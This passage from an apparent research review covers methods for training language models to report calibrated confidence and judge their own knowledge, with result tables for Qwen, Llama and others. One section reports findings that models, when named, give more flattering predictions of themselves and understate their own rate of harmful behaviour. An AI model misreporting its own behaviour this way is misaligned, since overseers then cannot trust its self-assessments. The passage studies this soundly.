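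The target for each attempt is halfway between the success rate of the group of attempts and that attempt's result. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 87.5% after a right answer and 37.5% after a wrong one. A single attempt's result is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of solving a problem, and averaging over a group reduces the noise.

The table gives results for Qwen3 8B over five sets of mostly competition mathematics, using the confidence the model states.

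| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Plain GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, one combined reward | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO, group success rate as target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, own result as target | 58.7% | 0.138 |

DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR, with a similar ECE. Its accuracy matched the 60.4% that plain GRPO reached without having to state a confidence. When GRPO also had to state a confidence, its accuracy fell by 3 points, leaving it only 0.9 points ahead of RLCR. DCPO also discriminated better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.78 on MATH-500. On three programming tests, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy and reduced ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

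The fifth row is the best evidence for separating the rewards, because combining them lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE. But Tan and colleagues point out that the absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. If six of eight attempts are right and the model cannot tell which, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting the median target, 87.5%, rather than the true 75%.

### Whether RLCR costs accuracy

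Other teams have since rerun RLCR. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that it reduced accuracy in all three models they trained. Wang and colleagues, whose mixed confidence targets were discussed with the supervised methods, found no reduction. The table compares accuracy on material similar to the training data.

| Study | Model and task | Plain reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
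| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek R1, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |

The tradeoff is usually small, but it can be large, and it varies between studies of the same model. This pattern is more consistent with a training problem than with a fundamental conflict. DCPO's advantage is also uncertain. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DCPO was slightly less accurate than RLCR (64.7%) and discriminated less well, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.82.

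Training confidence in a separate stage, after the model has learned the task, has produced mixed results. When Damani and colleagues did this with the squared-error reward, AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Wang and colleagues tested another two-stage method and found that it performed about as well as RLCR and was better calibrated on unfamiliar subjects.

Lee and Lee reduced the loss of accuracy by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. Their reward penalizes a difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Accuracy rose to 56.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and 56.7% for the Llama model, and ECE fell in every comparison with RLCR. With the extra penalties, the model maximizes its reward by stating a confidence slightly below its true chance of being right. This may account for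 part of the lower ECE, since RLCR models tend to stay overconfident on new subjects.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, left the reward unchanged but had the model predict whether each attempt would succeed, then doubled the training weight of attempts whose result contradicted the prediction. By the end of training, 24% of the science-question attempts that the model expected to succeed failed, compared with 34% for the baseline. Doubling the weight of all failures gave 25%, so the predictions added little on these questions. They seem to have helped more on a tool-use task, where the same rate was 34%, compared with 41% for the baseline and 39% when all failures had double weight.

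### How habitual confidence values hamper training

A model can learn only from rewards for what it writes, and most models rarely state low confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per mathematics problem from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered on a few high values even for wrong answers.

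To show why this matters, they treated the model as choosing from a fixed list of confidence values. If it writes value i with probability πᵢ, and that value earns uᵢ on average, the gradient for the value's underlying score is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. The squared-error penalty averages 0.54 if the model states 95% confidence and 0.24 if it states 40%. But a confidence value that the model almost never writes gets almost no reinforcement, however good it is.

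| How often the model states 40% | Gradient toward stating 40% |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.003 |
| 50% of the time | 0.076 |

The push toward the honest value is about 25 times weaker when the model starts with a strong habit of stating 95%.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC on the training problems did not rise, and the model kept using only a few confidence values per question. The trained model was 39 points less accurate on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, yet its average confidence was less than 10 points lower. RLCR still helped, raising average AUROC over eight mathematics tests from 0.72 to 0.82.

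Their remedy, CalibSFT, is supervised training on the mixed targets before reinforcement learning. Because 61% of these targets were exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learned to state low confidence after its wrong answers, but the researchers left those answers and the reasoning behind them out of the loss so that it would not learn the mistakes.

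| | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.78 | 0.324 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.85 | 0.173 | 0.73 |

Preparing the model with CalibSFT improved all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, and average accuracy rose slightly. CalibSFT alone did not generalize well. On other subjects, its AUROC was 0.61, below the untrained model's 0.66, so the later reinforcement learning was necessary for discrimination there.

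### Rewarding faithfulness instead

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026) describes RLMF, a method that mainly rewards a model for stating its own uncertainty faithfully. The model gives a confidence for each sentence it writes. RLMF estimates the model's internal confidence from how much repeated samples agree, and rewards stated confidences close to that estimate. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness, calibration to the truth and format.

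RLMF also asks the model to predict how faithful its confidence figures are. If F is the share of sentences with faithful figures and F′ is the model's prediction of that share, RLMF calculates

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

For responses that are more faithful than the group average, it multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by 1 + Z. Training therefore reinforces these responses most strongly when the model also judged them accurately. A separate model can later turn the numbers into phrases such as "probably", without further training.

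The difference from RLCR matters most when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a model repeats the same answer in 90% of samples but is right only 60% of the time. RLCR's reward is highest when the model states 60%, and RLMF's faithfulness reward is highest when it states 90%. A user who sees 90% learns that asking again will probably bring the same answer, but needs the 60% to decide whether to act on it. A practical advantage of faithful figures is that repeated sampling can check them even when nobody knows the right answer.

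The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one trivia set and tested on ten sets. In the table, "ordinary RL" uses the same rewards without the multiplier. The Brier score compares the truth with the model's internal confidence, not its stated confidence.

| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary RL | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
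| Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary RL | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF made both models' reports much more faithful. Compared with ordinary RL, it made internal confidence a better guide to whether answers were correct in Qwen3 8B, but a worse one in Llama 3.1 8B.

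## What models learn when trained to judge their own knowledge

A model can learn to give better confidence scores without checking whether it knows each answer. If it does badly on tax law, it can lower its confidence on every tax question. An outsider who had seen its test results could make the same adjustment. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) distinguishes such shortcuts from genuine awareness. Two training experiments from 2026 tried to find out which a trained model relies on.

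### Predicting accuracy before answering

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict their accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical exam MedMCQA and a set of generated arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. The researchers held out whole topics for testing, including eye medicine and easy multiplication.

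For each question, they calculated two quantities from the probabilities that the original model gave to the options:

accuracy = probability of the correct option

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights and a linear probe on the last layer, and trained both to predict the accuracy.

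On the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after, but the first figure uses a percentage the model wrote and the second uses the probe's output. The models wrote that percentage without worked examples or a chat template, which may have put the instruct versions at a disadvantage. A probe trained on the unmodified model would have been a fairer baseline. In the ConfTuner experiments, a single added layer on a frozen model achieved most of the gain in AUROC, so much of the information may have been in these models before training too.

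### The U-shaped plots

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The table shows three possible models.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Each other option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Has no idea | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Is firmly wrong | 1% | 97% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

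If a model's confidence follows the consistency of its answers, a plot of confidence against accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence is high on the right, where the model reliably answers correctly, low in the middle, where its answers vary, and high again on the far left, where it keeps giving the same wrong answer. If confidence followed accuracy instead, the plot would be a rising straight line.

Qwen3.5 9B produced such a U on the held-out medical topics. Its trained confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. The correlation with accuracy was still fairly high because a model that knows a subject well is usually right when it is consistent. Anyone with access to the option probabilities could calculate consistency directly, without training the model.

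In arithmetic the pattern was reversed, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the test and training questions. Easy multiplication resembles the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set, while eye medicine is a separate subject. Models trained on arithmetic followed consistency again when tested on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA, and models trained on those two sets followed consistency everywhere.

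The arithmetic result may have another explanation. The wrong options differed from the right one in only a few digits, so predicting accuracy this closely requires determining whether the favoured option is correct, not just which sums are generally hard. After 108,000 training questions, the added weights may have made the network better at arithmetic than the original model whose answers it was judging. In that case, the confidence came from extra capability, much as a second model can catch errors the first misses.

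The researchers also measured how much each of 38,581 test questions differed in meaning from the training questions. The greater the difference, the closer the models' confidence was to their consistency rather than their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Arithmetic probably accounts for much of this correlation. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence on arithmetic no longer followed accuracy much better than consistency, and the correlation fell to 0.07. On the other subjects, confidence followed consistency as strongly as before, so the probe was not simply picking up this pattern from the output layer.

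### Reading one's own state or learning one's track record

Yax and colleagues call following consistency first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own current state, how concentrated its beliefs are. This works for any question, and the models learned it early in training. They call following accuracy third-person metacognition, because the model learns its track record on familiar questions, as an observer could. The models learned this later. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, they eventually predicted their accuracy on individual training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the held-out topics.

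Only the first of these looks like self-knowledge in the ordinary sense, and it has a limit. A model that has absorbed a false belief from its training text may hold it as firmly as a true one. If both beliefs produce the same internal state, inspecting that state can't distinguish them. Yax and colleagues therefore suggest that errors a model makes with full consistency may be undetectable from the inside. They see a parallel in people and cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian, in which confidence in perceptual judgments followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

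The suggestion is probably too strong as a general rule, since the probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* detected self-consistent errors much better than chance. Those probes read the model's state after it had answered, which may help. But the result fits the weaker claim that consistent errors are much harder to detect than others. It also suggests that training confidence on agreement among samples mainly teaches the first-person signal.

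### ESMA: asking "do you know this?" separately

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained the yes-or-no judgment directly. In their method, evolution strategy for metacognitive alignment (ESMA), a model answers a trivia question in one conversation and "Do you know the answer to the following question?" in another. Neither reply can influence the other, so the model cannot judge its knowledge by rereading its answer.

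Their main measure is a version of the d′ used for abstention, with z defined as before:

d′ = z(share of "Yes" among questions answered correctly) − z(share of "Yes" among questions answered wrongly)

A value of 0 means the "Yes" and "No" replies carry no information, and the researchers consider a value of about 1 moderate. The shares in the table can be calculated from the study's other figures. Agreement is how often "Yes" went with a right answer or "No" with a wrong one.

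| | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68 | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58% | 50% | 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20 | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B after ESMA | 58% | 23% | 0.20 + 0.73 = 0.93 | 68.9% |

Gemini's high agreement is misleading. It answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have reached 92.7% agreement by replying "Yes" every time. The small Qwen model's replies matched its own results less often, but after training they separated known from unknown questions better.

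ESMA does not use gradients. In each of 750 rounds, it makes 32 copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and tests each one on 256 questions in both forms. It then updates the weights θ:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's standardized reward, N is the number of copies and α is the step size. The model moves toward the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. Park and colleagues chose this method because ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through two separate conversations. But reinforcement learning can also reward the pair of replies. In the same model, GRPO raised d′ to 0.70, using about four times as much compute.

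The reward gives one point for a right answer and one point for a "Yes" or "No" that matches the result. A model with a chance p of being right earns 2p on average by saying "Yes" and 1 by saying "No", so it should say "Yes" when p is above 50%. Deliberately answering wrongly and saying "No" also earns 1, so it never beats an honest attempt. But the reward gives the model no reason to try on questions where p is below 50%, unlike RLCR's reward.

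Changing the reward shows what each part contributes in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Reward | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 | 42.9% |
| Right answers only | 0.24 | 44.2% |
| Matching "Yes" or "No" only | 0.65 | 35.7% |
| Both | 0.93 | 41.9% |

Rewarding only right answers hardly improved the model's judgment of its knowledge, as the separate-training view predicts. This is a weak test of that view because accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Rewarding only the match at the usual step size made the model answer "I don't know" to every question, so the third row uses a smaller step.

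Part of the improvement from 0.20 to 0.93 was in how the model reported its knowledge. When Park and colleagues used the probability of "Yes" as a confidence score, the untrained model already had an AUROC of 0.67, and ESMA raised it to 0.75. Under the bell-curve model, those values correspond to a d′ of about 0.63 and 0.96, a gain of 0.33 rather than 0.73. More than half of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model answering "Yes" or "No" in a way that better reflects information it already had.

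Without ESMA training, larger models in the same family also had a higher d′, with 0.20, 0.29, 0.64 and 0.90 at 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. ESMA raised the largest only to 0.95. This is some of the better evidence that self-knowledge can come with general capability. Size alone does not explain the higher scores, since the older Qwen1.5 had a d′ of only 0.21 at 14 billion parameters, which ESMA raised to 0.88.

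### Controls for prompts, subjects and languages

A model could learn habits that work only for one prompt or one set of trivia. To test for this, Park and colleagues replaced the two questions with a single prompt that allowed "I don't know". In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of questions on which the model correctly answered or correctly declined rose from 60% to 78%, although it had never trained on that prompt. For the smallest model, d′ also rose on three other question sets, for example from 0.19 to 0.79 on Natural Questions. It rose by less than 0.25 in each of Chinese, Korean and Spanish, where the model answered under 10% of the questions correctly.

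Two earlier methods were also tested on the smallest Qwen model. A calibration method cut its expected calibration error from 0.80 to 0.08 but raised d′ only from 0.20 to 0.43. R-Tuning greatly improved the base version's score on R-Tuning's own metric, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. The R-Tuning comparison is somewhat unfair because the method trains a model to say whether it is sure after answering, while the d′ test requires that judgment beforehand, in an unfamiliar format.

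### The control with invented facts

A model might say "Yes" whenever a question contains names it has often met in pretraining. This strategy, which psychologists call the cue-familiarity heuristic, would work well on trivia even if the model never checked whether it could recall the answer. For their most demanding control, Park and colleagues therefore used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B for ten passes on half of the questions and answers, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia, so the model never practised judging its knowledge of the invented events.

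The last column gives the agreement the model would get by saying "No" to every question.

| | Accuracy | d′ | Agreement | Agreement if always "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 0.23 | 76.18% | 98.55% |
| After learning the facts | 51.64% | 0.20 | 53.92% | 48.36% |
| After ESMA | 51.09% | 0.65 | 48.97% | 48.91% |

The second row supports the view that self-knowledge needs its own training. The model had gained 50 points of accuracy, but its "Yes" and "No" replies barely predicted which of the new questions it could answer.

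Park and colleagues take the rise in d′ to 0.65 as evidence that the model consults its internal state, since names familiar from pretraining could not help. The agreement figures cast doubt on this, because agreement after ESMA was almost exactly what the model would get by always saying "No". An accuracy of 51.09%, a d′ of 0.65 and an agreement of 48.97% are compatible only if the model said "Yes" to fewer than one question in a thousand. Unless one of the printed figures is wrong, the model denied knowing nearly all the facts it had just learned, and its d′ depends on a handful of replies. AUROC would be more informative because it does not depend on the model's threshold for saying "Yes", but the study reports it only for trivia.

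The design also leaves two gaps. The model saw each training question ten times, so it could have learned to recognise those questions without checking whether it could recall the answers. It also learned the facts before ESMA, so the test doesn't show whether its self-assessment would be accurate for facts learned later. This matters to someone who trains a model's self-assessment and then teaches it new medical facts. The researchers could not compare ESMA with PPO or GRPO on this test, because both made the model forget the invented facts.

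Park and colleagues suggest that a specialized subnetwork may exist, because applying only the largest 10% of ESMA's weight changes produced about three-quarters of the gain in d′. The evidence for this is thin. The important changes were spread evenly over the whole network, and even in normally distributed random noise, the largest 10% of values account for about 44% of the sum of squares. A comparison with weight changes from training on some other skill would show whether this concentration is unusual.

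### How much of a model's ability is peculiar to it

Tests of self-knowledge can succeed only if there is something about the model to know. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of each model's behaviour on nine evaluations was its own and how much it shared with other models. Their pool included three frontier models, each tested with and without reasoning, and six smaller ones. The share peculiar to a model is at most

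1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's scores and the average scores of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the scores. If r were 0.83 and c were 0.85, for example, the share would be about 5%.

For accuracy across MMLU subjects, the share was about 4%. Subjects that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others, so a model could predict its own profile very well by knowing what is difficult for models in general. A good prediction would therefore not be evidence of self-knowledge. This also weakens the case that the track record a model learns is about itself, since it would learn nearly the same thing from other models' exam results.

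The 4% applies to whole subjects, not to individual questions. Two models can both score 70% in history but answer different questions correctly. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on questions that only one of them could answer, they found a small signal specific to each model. A search for a distinct mechanism therefore has to use individual questions on which models differ.

Behaviour is far more individual in agentic tasks that test whether a model keeps to a policy. The share reached about 97% there, so a model had plenty to know about itself, but models' direct predictions of their own behaviour in these tasks were almost useless. Averaged over all nine evaluations, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when a model had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it saw the exact test items. The correlation was 0.28 when models were asked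 what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and 0.35 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave rather than a model of themselves. Naming the model made its answers more flattering, and it put its own rate of harmful behaviour 15 points lower than a generic agent's. Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions. But it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning.

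These results are evidence against a general ability of models to know themselves, but they are consistent with a narrow one. While processing a question, a model can represent how concentrated its possible answers are. But no single pass through the network represents how often the model would break a rule across hundreds of situations, so it may have no internal signal to base an estimate on.

### Recognising a name and recalling the facts

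Interpretability research offers the clearest candidate for a distinct mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into simpler components, to find directions that indicate whether the model recognises a person, film or other entity. Pushing the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about ones it didn't.

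*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar mechanism. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities, such as Michael Jordan, switch that default off. A name such as Andrej Karpathy can be familiar enough to switch it off even when the model doesn't know the requested fact, which explains some invented answers.

Recognition is thus at least partly separate from recall, and either can occur without the other. But the two interact. Ferrando and colleagues found that the recognition directions disrupt the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes forward. These directions came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that chat tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. Pretraining can therefore produce some of the mechanisms for self-knowledge without deliberate training.

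But this mechanism detects familiarity, the cue that the invented-facts control was meant to exclude. It could indicate that a model has some information about Michael Jordan, but not whether that information includes his dentist's name.

Deciding whether to answer also seems to involve its own components. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models on answerable and unanswerable questions. It compared the score of the most likely first token of an answer with that of the most likely first token of a refusal. The difference separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.81, but still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. A typical model's decision depended mainly on about 5% of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The components that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured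 abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the decision.

A small classifier trained on the activations of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model itself. This supports the view that models have more information than they use. But many of the questions were unanswerable for anyone, for example because a necessary document was missing. The components may therefore detect a defective question rather than a gap in the model's own knowledge.

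Other experiments insert an internal state into a model and test whether the model can report it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activation pattern for a concept to a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In this test, the report has to depend causally on the state it describes, a condition that most confidence studies do not meet.

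*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced this ability in open models and found that noticing an injection and naming the concept rely on largely different layers. In one family of models, OLMo 3.1 32B, the base and supervised versions could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. The ability first appeared after DPO, although nobody had trained the models for it. DPO can therefore add one kind of self-monitoring, even though it increased confident factual errors in other models. Noticing an injected concept does not require knowing whether an answer is true, so the same training could improve one ability and harm the other.
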